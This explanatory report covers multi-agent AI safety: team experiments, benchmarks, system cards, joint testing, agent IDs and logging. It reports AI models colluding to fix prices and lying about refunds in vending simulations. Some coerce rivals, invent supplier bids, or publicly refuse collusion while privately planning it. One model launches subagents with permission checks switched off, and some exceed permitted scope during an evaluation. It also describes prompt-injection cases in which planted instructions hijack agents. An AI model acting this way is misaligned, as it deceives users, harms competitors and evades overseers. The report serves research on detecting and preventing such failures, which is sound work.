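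Anthropic also tested whether groups of agents can pool facts scattered among them. Suppose four agents must choose between job candidates X and Y. All four know the same two good things about X, and each knows one good thing about Y that the others don't. If every fact counts equally, each agent alone sees two points for X and one for Y, but together they have two for X and four for Y. Anthropic gave groups of four agents problems of this type, 400 times per model. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the weaker groups failed because the agents didn't share the decisive facts or didn't give them enough weight.

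In the job-queue experiment, agents had to get work through a system with limited capacity. Having no other way to coordinate, they set up small programs that each contacted the system 30 times a second. One run reached 2.4 million requests, about as many as 22 such programs would send in an hour, and the system accepted 117 of them. Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs the system could have handled, so it's unclear how much capacity the requests wasted. An agent with the queue to itself could send requests this often without crowding out others, so a tester might not notice the behavior.

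Anthropic sees the flood as one example of how alike the agents are. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their branch of the shared code the same name. Agents running other companies' models can also behave alike, and a small change sometimes helps. In the two-service experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, showing each agent a different number instead of the same one raised the average number of completed jobs, out of a possible eight, from 5.12 to 7.25 with OpenAI's Sol and from 5.50 to 7.25 with Google's Gemini. But agents running Anthropic's Haiku all chose the same service whatever number they saw.

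A group of agents can also find things that separate agents miss, which matters for tests of dangerous abilities. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. When the agents ran Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws, while agents working independently found 21. The group processed about four times as much text, and roughly half of its finds were outside the code the independent agents were told to search. Within that code, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable for the amount of text processed. But only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so a developer who tested only independent agents would miss some of what the model can find.

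Anthropic acknowledges that agents in real use will have different backgrounds and "presumably, won't all be Claudes". Agents in a mixed market might collude less than copies of one model, or they might fail in ways that copies don't. In one experiment, an agent instead had to make decisions based on reports from four scripted informants, one of which lied at a fixed rate. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Scripted partners are cheap to run and behave the same way every time, but they can't adapt to the model under test as a real counterparty would.

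### Why teams did worse, and which remedies worked

Two studies from the Anthropic Fellows Program, both with co-authors at Anthropic, looked for causes and remedies. Srinivasan and colleagues studied diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Psychologists have studied this tendency in bystanders to emergencies since the 1960s.

In their sepsis task, the project manager divided the software into eight parts and gave one to each programmer. A language model then read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tried the finished program on real data, whether any had noticed that it was harming patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. Across the five Claude models, single agents caught about 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams did. After the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours, the difference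 shrank to about 4 points, which suggests that the behaviours account for 84% of it.

This is good evidence for diffusion of responsibility, with two reservations. The model that read the transcripts knew how each run had turned out, so it may have been more likely to see neglect in the bad ones, although it had to support each judgement with a quotation. The explanation also fitted less well on a second task, a program that recommends news articles. On that task, the same three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

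On the sepsis task, having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not reliably close it either. A group chat helped the two most capable models somewhat.

Naming one programmer as safety lead, with the power to change any file, worked better and raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points on average. When the manager also wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work, the gain was about 32 points, and teams did about as well as single agents. The specification alone added about 15 points. It didn't make agents test the whole system more often, so the researchers infer that it made them more cautious within their own parts. On the news task, the combination brought teams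 close to single agents with every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams remained 8 points behind.

Paliskara and colleagues had each agent serve a different person and found that teams did worse than one shared agent in all four settings. The study included GPT and Qwen models, so the problem isn't confined to Claude, but each team ran on a single model.

The causes differed between settings. In the computing test, many agents in large teams never did anything. Among Sonnet 5 agents, 66% acted in teams of four but only 10% in teams of sixteen. In another setting, personal assistants arranged a shared food order or booking, and one user had a special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The agent that placed the order had been sent the request in at least 94% of runs, but it had the message in view when it ordered in only 47% to 67% of runs. Many agents had placed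 the order before reading their messages.

Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed group orders with a check that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with about 46% of reruns without any change. When only a lead agent could check out, the rate was 47%, hardly an improvement. A lead made a large difference in the computing test, where Claude teams of four and eight with a lead that ranked jobs by value did better than the single shared agent.

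All of these remedies need somebody who can impose them. A company can appoint a safety lead among its own agents, and a booking platform can refuse to complete an order while messages are unread. Strangers' assistants that meet on the open internet have no common manager, and Paliskara and colleagues warn against assuming that one will exist. Using one agent for everybody avoids many of these problems, but only if all the users are willing to send it their requests.

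### Cartels in the vending-machine business

A closely watched interaction test comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, Vending-Bench 2 gives a model $500 to run a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The model negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and deals with customers, and its score is the money it has at the end. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location and can email, pay and trade with one another.

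Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel to fix prices in the Arena. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, which Andon Labs published that May, lists the misconduct the company had seen from Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. These models had formed cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

Anthropic traced the behaviour to part of its own training. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* (2026) reports that this part covered business skills and robustness against adversarial agents, and that Anthropic left it out of Opus 4.8. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 no longer lied about refunds or coerced competitors, but still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, which the Cooperative AI Foundation published on 26 August 2026, therefore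 overstates the improvement when it reports that the bad behaviour disappeared.

Opus 4.8 earned less in the simulation than Opus 4.7, probably because of the change. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* (2026), also noted some backsliding in adversarial situations and in resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. He thought the missing training was the likely reason. Anderson makes the broader point that developers want agents that others can't exploit, but training for this may produce agents that exploit others.

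The improvement did not carry over to the next release. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, posted on 9 June 2026, called Claude Fable 5 a step back towards the earlier models. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that in an Arena contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 initiated collusion, and that in separate business simulations it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten even if the two models had the same underlying rate. In one case, Fable 5 publicly refused to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices, so only asking the model whether it would fix prices would not have revealed the plan.

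Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the model that was best at reaching truces over the shared code also formed cartels in most of the business simulations. The truces and the cartels were both agreements between agents with conflicting interests. A developer who trained or selected models simply for cooperating with other agents could therefore get more harmful cartels as well as more welcome truces.

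In July, Andon Labs put Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in the Arena together. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), the models could email one another under pseudonyms, and they began coordinating prices after learning that their machines would compete on a busy street. Reece (2026), summarising a TechCrunch article, reports that Sol persuaded the other two to charge at least $2.15 for drinks, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

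Sol finished first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. The $11,182 that some press coverage reported for Opus 5 was its average in the single-player version. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 also invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

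Days earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 had described it as the company's "most aligned model to date" on an automated audit of behaviour. Both findings can be right. Opus 5 never interfered with other users' jobs without consent in the computing test by Paliskara and colleagues, but the score in the vending simulation depends only on profit. Opus 5 may also have treated the business as a game, since Fable 5 had described price-fixing there as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". The Arena results are therefore a reason to check how these models behave when companies use them to set prices, but they don't show how often price-fixing would happen.

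### What the system cards report

Anderson also criticised what developers publish about such tests. He wrote that Vending-Bench Arena was the only multi-agent evaluation in any system card, apart from some basic capability tests in the card for Opus 5.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 had a section on multi-agent search. In its card for Opus 4.6, from February 2026, Anthropic reported that a multi-agent system scored 86.57% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, compared with 83.73% for the best single agent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, dated 9 June, has a full multi-agent section with tests of searching and programming. It also lists Vending-Bench among its capability tests, and its alignment assessment includes a section on external testing by Andon Labs.

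Anderson's underlying complaint is fairer, because the multi-agent sections measure how well teams perform, not how safely they behave. In the main test for Opus 5, five or ten copies work on the same problem and can message one another, and one copy leads. Anthropic reports their score, speed and cost. The ten-agent team scored 93.6% on BrowseComp, 3.1 points above the best single agent, and worked almost six times as fast as a single agent with a large budget. On a programming test, a team of five reached a given score 2.2 times as fast as one agent.

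Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 narrows the multi-agent section to the programming test. Neither this card nor the Opus 5 card lists Vending-Bench in its contents, so readers can't follow that result from one card to the next. The September card also reports that Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found very rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 launched subagents (helpers that work under its direction) with their permission checks switched off.

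Anthropic could learn more from the agent-team tests it already runs. The tests produce complete logs, so Anthropic could count how often one agent overwrote another's work, claimed to have checked something it hadn't, or saw a fault and left it alone. These counts would matter to customers, who can now use agent teams themselves. With *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic announced a feature that lets Claude plan a task and run hundreds of subagents in parallel.

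Anderson's claim also covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. If he is right, their cards contained no multi-agent evaluation other than Vending-Bench Arena as of late August 2026. He doesn't say which cards he checked, and his mistake about Anthropic's is a reason for some caution about the rest.

### Published research and binding tests

A binding interaction test would need a specified measurement before release, a limit, and a consequence if the model exceeds it. Anthropic's August experiments are research with no limit or consequence attached, so the company can act on the results or ignore them.

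Anthropic's recent cards describe thresholds in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, for help with chemical and biological weapons and for the automation of AI research. The framework also covers the danger that a misaligned model with wide access could do serious damage. None of these sets a limit on how models behave towards one another. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic writes that its risk assessment "begins with capability evaluations of individual models".

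Interaction results can still influence a release informally. Anthropic states in the September card that input from external testers contributes to its decisions about launching models, so a worrying report from Andon Labs could in principle delay a launch. Fable 5's release suggests that this influence is weak. Anthropic dated that model's card 9 June, the day Andon Labs published its findings, and the card has a section on Andon Labs' testing, so the company presumably knew about the misconduct before the release and went ahead. It may have had good reasons, since price-fixing in a simulation is much less serious than the catastrophic harms its framework addresses. The change to Opus 4.8's training is the clearest example of an interaction result affecting a model, and no published rule required it.

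The evidence about other developers' frameworks is less direct. A company that made releases depend on an interaction test would probably report the result in its system card. If Anderson is right about those cards, no other frontier developer had such a test in August 2026, or at least none had made one public.

Developers have a reasonable case against adopting a fixed limit now. The choice of task could decide whether a model passed, as Mythos Preview's opposite results on the sepsis and news tasks suggest. Many of the remedies also involve changing something other than the model. A team that fails because it has no safety lead needs to be organised differently, and the deployer may be responsible for that.

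But the results also depend on the model. In the conflict over the shared code, models from one developer behaved very differently in the same set-up, and the change to Opus 4.8's training reduced misconduct on Vending-Bench. Developers could make a more modest commitment to repeat the same few interaction tests for every major model, publish the results and explain any deterioration before release. Nobody would have to decide how much collusion is acceptable, and Anthropic would have had to explain why Fable 5 did worse than Opus 4.8.

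A stricter rule would need more runs than researchers usually report. Suppose a developer promised not to release a model if more than 5% of conflicts over shared code ended without a truce. The result for Mythos 5 corresponds to roughly two failures in 120 runs. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends to almost 6%, so the model would not clearly pass. With eight failures in 480 runs, the same observed rate, the upper end would fall to about 3.3%. The developer would also have to decide whether an agent that locks out its rivals and later lets them back in has failed, because a rule based only on how the conflict ended would count that as a success.

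## Who could test agents from different developers together?

Agents from rival companies will interact once they are released, but Hammond and colleagues warn that commercial secrecy could keep the companies from testing them together beforehand.

Suppose two companies each plan to release a purchasing agent next month. To test the agents against each other before release, at least one company must let somebody else run its model. That outsider would learn how capable the model is and roughly when it will come out. A realistic test also needs the agent's instructions and tools, which show how the company builds its products. The test transcripts are sensitive too, because each company could use them to study how the other's agent negotiates and train its own to take advantage.

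### Who could run the tests

Developers could avoid much of this problem by taking turns. If company A releases an agent in March and company B plans to release one in June, B can buy ordinary access to A's agent in May and test the two together. When A prepares a new version for September, it can test that version against B's agent from June. If every developer did this, each pair of models would meet in a test before the later one came out, and nobody would have to lend a rival an unreleased model. (For larger groups, developers would have to pick a sample, because the number of possible line-ups grows so quickly.)

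Taking turns leaves some gaps. It doesn't work for two models that come out in the same week. A company may update its model after a rival has tested against it, and its business customers add instructions that the rival never sees. B's unreleased agent may also have to send its messages to A's computers, where A could read them. B can change only its own agent, so if A's agent is at fault, B has to tell A and hope that A fixes it.

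Two developers could close some of these gaps by cooperating directly. OpenAI and Anthropic set a precedent in 2025, when each ran safety tests on the other's models. According to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*, the tests covered OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and both companies temporarily eased some safeguards. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* lists what they looked for: sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), whistleblowing, self-preservation, helping people misuse the models, and abilities that could undermine safety tests and oversight.

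None of these is about how Claude and GPT agents treat each other. Anthropic did use an auditor agent to build scenarios and probe the model under test, so two models exchanged messages, but one was the examiner. All six models were already on the market. The exercise is therefore a precedent for giving a rival special access and publishing the results, but not for testing how agents interact or sharing unreleased models. Bilateral deals also multiply quickly, since six developers would need 15 to cover every pair.

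An industry body could replace those 15 deals with one. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its members have since agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats, so B could tell A through the Forum about a faulty agent. But the members fund the Forum and could steer it away from tests that embarrass them. It also wouldn't cover developers that aren't members. Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3 competed against Claude and GPT agents in the July vending contest, was not among those six companies.

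A safety institute could act as a neutral host, a role that Hammond and colleagues suggest for governments. It could hold several companies' models in one secure environment, test how their agents interact, and tell each company only how its own agent behaved and whether the joint outcome was harmful. The UK AI Security Institute has shown that it can handle models from competing developers. In July 2026 it began a cybersecurity evaluation of models from OpenAI and another lab, and some of the models went beyond the permitted scope. In its account of the evaluation, OpenAI doesn't report any interaction between the two companies' agents.

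Such a host's main weakness is that it would depend on the companies it tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control over a test's design from control over the resources it needs, such as computing power, funding and access to models. In the 12 African evaluation projects it covers, evaluators who controlled only the design had partial independence at most. An institute that borrows unreleased models would be in a similar position, because a developer could withdraw its model after an unwelcome result. Nationality is another difficulty, since a Chinese developer may not want to give an unreleased model to a British or American government body, and a British or American developer may be just as reluctant to give one to a Chinese body.

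Independent testers can start without anyone's permission once the models are on sale. Andon Labs did so with its vending contest, and the non-profit Sage runs the AI Village, a continuing public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. These testers usually see only what goes into a model and what comes out. This limits multi-agent testing less than other safety research, because much of what matters is what the agents do to one another. But it makes tacit collusion hard to detect, since the evidence may lie in reasoning that the developer keeps hidden. Adan and colleagues add that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. The biggest drawback is that independent tests that rely on public access come too late to influence the release.

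These options have different weaknesses, so they would work best in combination. Developers could test each new model against their rivals' public ones, and independent testers could check the results. A safety institute would then handle only the cases that need a trusted host, such as models released at nearly the same time and tests of dangerous abilities.

### What competition law allows

Rivals that cooperate on testing also have to consider competition law, which restricts agreements and exchanges of information that reduce competition. Joint testing is not illegal in itself, but the riskiest subjects to discuss are prices, customers and plans for future products.

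In the United States, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 gives joint research and testing some protection from antitrust liability. Courts must weigh a venture's benefits against its harm to competition instead of treating it as automatically illegal. Partners that notify the authorities are also liable only for actual damages if they lose a case, rather than the usual triple damages. The protection doesn't cover exchanges of information about prices, costs or marketing unless the research reasonably requires them.

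A European case shows where cooperation on a technical standard becomes unlawful. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million over talks with Daimler about cleaning diesel exhaust. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. Carmakers may discuss such technology, but these three had reached an understanding not to clean exhaust better than the law required, even though they could.

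By the same reasoning, AI developers can probably share test scenarios, descriptions of failures and fixes. Agreeing not to test beyond a common minimum would be much harder to defend, as would using the tests to learn one another's prices and launch dates. Agreeing to hold back releases would also be risky, even for a good safety reason, because it limits what customers can buy. A neutral host makes cooperation safer because it can receive the models and pass on only the safety findings.

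### What public bodies have tested

The largest public effort so far is a joint exercise on agents by a network of safety institutes and similar government offices, described in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Participants came from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the European Commission. The United States did not take part. Singapore's institute led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK institute led one on cybersecurity.

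For the fraud and leakage strand, the organisers assembled 158 tasks, translated them from English into eight other languages and gave them to two models. In one kind of task, an agent reads a file for its user, and the file contains an instruction to send the user's money to somebody else. The agent passes if it ignores that instruction and carries on with the original job. In another kind, the user asks the agent to post tweets from a file, and one of the tweets contains a password.

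The two agents did not interact. Each worked with simulated tools, and two other models and human annotators then judged the record of what it had done. In some of the public tests that supplied the tasks, a language model had improvised the tools' responses. The organisers replaced that model with handwritten code so that an agent working in Korean would get the same responses as one working in French. This was sensible for comparing languages, but it removed the part of the set-up that most resembled a second agent. The cybersecurity strand's additional analyses cover the wording of prompts and bugs in the virtual machines, not agents' effects on one another.

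Seah and colleagues say the aim was to learn how to test agents, and that the models' results were not the main focus. The institutes' roles were uneven. Singapore ran the main fraud and leakage tests, while France and South Korea ran variations of their own. Kenya's institute wrote ten of the fraud tasks and their tools, but Adan and colleagues found no record of it running a model. Across the network's three published joint exercises, the institutes that led also ran the models. A joint finding on interacting agents could therefore depend on the equipment of one or two institutes, even if many countries are named on the report.

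Outside the joint exercises, the UK institute has studied the tools that agents use, including work cited by the Gradient Institute on servers that offer these tools through a common protocol. The share of them showing signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. Agents can therefore affect one another through the tools they write, even if they never exchange a message. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation listed multi-agent threats as a separate category when it asked the public for information on agent security. It has also worked on tests of hijacking, in which planted instructions take over an agent.

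| Public body | Relevant work | Did the agents interact? |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Led the joint cybersecurity strand; evaluated two labs' models in July 2026; studied tools written by agents | No interaction reported |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Requested information on multi-agent threats; worked on hijacking tests | No: hijacking tests examine one agent facing planted instructions |
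| EU AI Office | Ran tests designed by others in the network's joint exercises | No, in the fraud and leakage strand |
| Singapore's institute | Led the fraud and leakage strand and ran its main tests | No: each agent worked alone |
| Japan's institute | Took part in the joint exercise on agents | No, in the fraud and leakage strand |

A routine interaction test would use the same few scenarios for every major model and report the results each time. Judging by this record, the institutes remain at the research stage, and most of the research concerns single agents. The joint exercise could still be a starting point. Its organisers could keep the fraud tasks and replace the simulated recipient or supplier with another developer's agent.

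### The Australian framework

In August 2026, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the Gradient Institute's framework. It has three tiers, based on who controls the agents, and each tier has its own failures and controls.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Failures that become important | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation, which runs every agent | Misread handovers, errors that spread, false consensus | Fixed formats for messages, checks on the final result, tests of the whole system |
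| Federated governance | Several organisations under a shared agreement | Deceptive bargaining, collusion, exhausted shared resources | Agreed definitions, cooling-off periods, joint testing, automatic limits |
| Open environments | Nobody; some participants adopt voluntary standards | Fake identities, agents that gain control of shared infrastructure | Narrow permissions, distrust of unknown agents, tests against hostile ones |

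With each tier, risks accumulate and the deploying organisation can fix fewer of them alone. The framework also groups controls by whether they prevent failures, limit damage, check that other controls work, or supply the records and identities that the rest rely on.

One of its examples shows why transactions between companies need safeguards in the marketplace as well as in the agent. A buyer authorises a purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, the buyer notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Inside one company, a manager could cancel the order, but here the seller may already have acted on it, and the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process. The Gradient Institute suggests that the agent seek confirmation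 before it commits, and that the marketplace allow a cooling-off period.

The framework suggests using different models so that agents don't all make the same mistake, but this control is weaker than it sounds. The framework also cites a study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Agents from several companies also shared a mistake in the AI Village, where they spent days looking for a contact list that never existed.

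The framework goes further on joint testing than the institutes have in practice. For the federated tier, it lists "mandatory joint testing" in a shared environment, with the results open to all participants. The obligation would come from a contract between the participants, not from a statute. This suggests that whoever runs the marketplace where the agents meet could also do the testing. The operator can refuse entry to an untested agent, and it loses business if agents cheat its customers. But it may care less about harm elsewhere, and if it takes a percentage of each sale, collusion between sellers' agents could even raise its income.

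Joint testing doesn't work in open environments because nobody can require unknown agents to be included. Organisations can still test their own agents against a capable adversary, as the Gradient Institute advises.

The Gradient Institute states that its report "does not make policy recommendations", and leaves each organisation to decide which of these controls justify their cost. For governments, the report identifies problems that neither companies nor voluntary groups can solve, such as issuing identities to agents across the open internet, and leaves the remedies to regulators and legal scholars. Australia paid for the report but has not adopted any of the controls as policy, and the report carries a notice that it doesn't commit the Australian government to any course of action.

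Demand for joint tests is still low, partly because few companies have a pressing reason to pay for them. In mid-2026, the Gradient Institute found through interviews with industry that companies rarely connected agents on purpose, and that those with customer-facing agents mostly kept them to narrow tasks. Joint tests would be easier to set up now, before many companies depend on untested connections.

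### What the Singapore Consensus adds

The 2026 Singapore Consensus comes closest to an international agreement on what such tests should cover. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several safety institutes. Its research agenda includes adversarial testing of several agents working together among its priorities, and a companion report covers managing the risks of agents.

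One of the companion report's ten principles is "multi-agent stability". Under it, deployers should test for behaviour that emerges when agents interact, even if each agent has passed its own evaluation. Agent developers should work out beforehand how errors could spread or build up. Where several deployments share models or tools, the contributors treat testing across them as a shared responsibility.

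The contributors, who include frontier developers and governments, draw on the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report. They adopt its division of failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and repeat its criticism that adversarial tests usually assume a malicious human rather than a malicious agent. They also cite it on the commercial obstacles to joint testing.

The Consensus acknowledges that detecting harmful interactions may require coordination between developers, but it doesn't name a host, set a timetable or say who would pay. These omissions are unsurprising, since it is described as a scientific agenda and not a policy document. Still, shared responsibility is easy to neglect. Srinivasan and colleagues found the same problem in teams of agents, which did better once one member was clearly in charge of safety.

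The contributors make a good case that rivals have reason to cooperate. Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but share information about aviation safety, because an accident can damage confidence in the whole industry. The comparison works well for failures that frighten every developer's customers, but less well when an agent exploits a rival's agent to get its own user a better price, since the exploiting agent's developer gains from that behaviour.

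### Who pays for the research

Hammond and colleagues name three funders whose support could extend to multi-agent risks: the Cooperative AI Foundation, the US National Science Foundation and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The Cooperative AI Foundation started in 2021 with a $15 million philanthropic commitment. The National Science Foundation announced a $20 million programme on the safety of learning systems in 2023, with money from Open Philanthropy, but it was not specifically about interaction between agents. The British agency has since set aside £50 million for Scaling Trust, a programme on how agents can coordinate and negotiate securely on people's behalf.

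Only part of this money is for interaction tests. The Cooperative AI Foundation also funds theory, events and training, and Scaling Trust aims as much to make agents useful to one another as to find out how they fail.

They are large enough to develop good tests but not to run them indefinitely. The illustrative plan for testing one new model in groups of four, at $2 a run, would cost $880,000. The Cooperative AI Foundation's entire founding commitment would pay for about 17 such plans. A handful of developers, each releasing several models a year, could use those up within a year or two. Routine testing would need regular funding, either from the developers whose models are tested or from the safety institutes' budgets.

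## How could deployed agents be identified, monitored and stopped?

Even well-funded testing can't include every partner an agent will interact with after release, so researchers also want ways to tell deployed agents apart, monitor how they affect one another and stop them when something goes wrong.

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to buy 20 chairs for no more than $3,500. A software company, the deployer, runs the agent as a service. On an online marketplace, the agent negotiates with a furniture shop's sales agent, which has a different deployer, and they agree on $140 a chair, or $2,800. A month later the manager notices that the office paid $3,200, including $400 for a warranty that nobody at the office had asked for. To find out what happened, the manager needs to know which agents were involved, who runs them and what each did.

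### What an agent ID contains

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, meaning one run of the system for one user, like a single chat session. The ID consists of a unique identifier and information about the instance. In the simplest version, the identifier gives the system's name followed by the instance's. The office's agent might be purchaser-4:83127, and another customer's agent on the same system purchaser-4:83128.

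Chan and colleagues suggest that deployers start by attaching three things to each instance's ID: the system card, a record of past incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any instances that created it or that it created. In one of their examples, a user has an agent run a telephone scam through many sub-agents, and investigators use the linked IDs to trace a single call back to the agent behind all of them. Police could probably find the user through internet addresses anyway, so in this case the IDs would mainly save time.

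Identifying the model alone would not be enough, because copies of one model can behave differently. A user may have given one copy unusual instructions, or an attacker may have hijacked it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that two agents from the same release also share a model hash, a short code computed from the model's weights. The hash can therefore narrow down which agent acted, but it can't identify the agent.

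A login, by contrast, tells one service which account is making a request. If the manager gives the agent the office's marketplace password, the marketplace's records will show the manager buying the chairs. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes such password sharing as common and warns that it creates gaps in accountability. It is better to give the agent its own access token, a string of characters that works like a key. But a simple token works for anyone who gets hold of it, and each service issues its own, so the same agent would have unrelated tokens at the marketplace and the bank. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) suggests giving each agent an identifier that works anywhere on the internet and maps to a local one in its home organisation, which can then vouch for the agent.

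Nobody can sue an agent, so an ID does little to help recover the $400 unless it leads to a person or company. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare such an ID to a car's number plate. Anyone can read the plate, but finding the owner requires access to a register. Similarly, a trusted intermediary could keep the name of an agent's user and reveal it only when somebody has a legal claim.

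The deployer is the obvious issuer of the ID, since it starts the instance and knows which customer it is for. The marketplace has to check that nobody altered the ID on the way, that the named deployer issued it, and that it belongs to the agent presenting it. Ordinary encrypted connections protect against alteration. A digital signature shows who issued the ID, because only the deployer has the secret key that produces the signature. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. To stop one agent from using another's genuine ID, the deployer can cryptographically tie each ID to the messages its agent sends.

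A genuine ID can still carry bad information. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card, so an ID linking to that card would have given outdated information. Outside certifiers aren't always more reliable. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often didn't check them. A 2009 study by Edelman, which the infrastructure paper cites, found that TRUSTe-certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, presumably because dubious sites had the most to gain from looking respectable.

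The marketplace could use a registry to find out which company is behind an ID, how to contact it and whether it has withdrawn the ID. Listing every instance would be impractical, because every new session would need an entry. Listing only deployers and their systems would need far fewer entries. The marketplace could look up purchaser-4 and send its complaint, with the number 83127, to the deployer, which knows the customer. The Cooperative AI Foundation's memo calls for registries of models, which would be shorter still but wouldn't show who runs a particular agent.

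### What the logs of one purchase would show

An activity log records what an agent received and what it did. Chan, Ezell and colleagues note in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) that a deployer can see all of its agents' inputs and outputs, while a service sees only its own dealings with them. If the warranty was on the bill because the shop's product page contained an instruction for visiting agents to include it, the companies involved would each have a record of part of what happened.

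| Who keeps the log | What the log shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's deployer | The manager's request, the product page as the agent read it, and the order | What the shop told its own agent |
| Seller's deployer | The shop's instructions, the negotiation and the order | What the manager asked for |
| Marketplace | The product page, both agents' IDs, and other customers' orders from this shop | Both sides' private instructions |
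| Payment company | A payment of $3,200, with the payer, the payee and the time | The negotiation, and usually the items |
| Developer hosting the buyer's model | The text that the model read and wrote | Whether the chairs or the payment arrived |

The payment company would see nothing wrong, since $3,200 is below the manager's limit. The seller's deployer would see a buyer's agent ordering a warranty, which is normal. Only the buyer's deployer could compare the request with the line on the product page and work out that the agent had followed the shop's instruction instead of the manager's. Only the marketplace could discover that 300 other orders, placed by agents from many deployers, included the same unwanted warranty. If the order and the payment carry the same agent ID, an investigator can use it to match the records instead of guessing from times and amounts.

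The records may be gone by the time anyone looks for them. Many business customers want assurances that their data stays private, and Chan and colleagues found that some cloud companies offered not to keep logs. Google's version still kept them for 72 hours, but the manager took a month to notice the warranty, and by then those logs would have been deleted. Longer storage would help with slow harms, though it costs more and exposes more private information. A reasonable compromise would be to keep records of payments and contracts for months and everything else for days.

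### What becomes visible only across agents

Monitoring each agent separately can miss what a group of agents does. In their paper on visibility, Chan and colleagues suggest using agent IDs to track which agents interact, and flagging when some measure of their joint behaviour passes a threshold. For collusion, the measure could be how closely the agents' prices move together.

Such a flag would justify an investigation but not an automatic penalty. If two shops' agents both raise the price of a chair from $140 to $147 on the same morning, they may be colluding, or the price of timber may have gone up. The marketplace can't tell which from the prices alone, and it doesn't see the shops' costs. The matching prices in Anthropic's experiment were ambiguous in the same way.

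Errors that spread between agents are easier to trace, because the same false statement appears in one agent's records after another. In the AI Village, observers could follow the search for a non-existent contact list because the experiment was public. If the agents belonged to different companies, the evidence would be split across several private logs, and each company would see only that its agent had received a plausible message and passed it on.

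Surges are the easiest pattern to spot. If 5,000 agents each check a shop's stock once a minute at random moments, the shop gets about 83 requests a second. If they all run the same model and react to the same news, the shop could get 5,000 requests in one second, even though no agent has sent more than usual. The shop would notice the surge immediately but might not know its cause. If the requests carried system IDs, the shop could count how many came from a given system, such as purchaser-4, and alert that system's deployer.

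Chan and colleagues distinguish logging from real-time monitoring, which can check behaviour as it happens without storing it, as when a chat service deletes a harmful message. Real-time monitoring is better for privacy but only catches problems that people already know how to recognise, so investigators need logs to find new ones.

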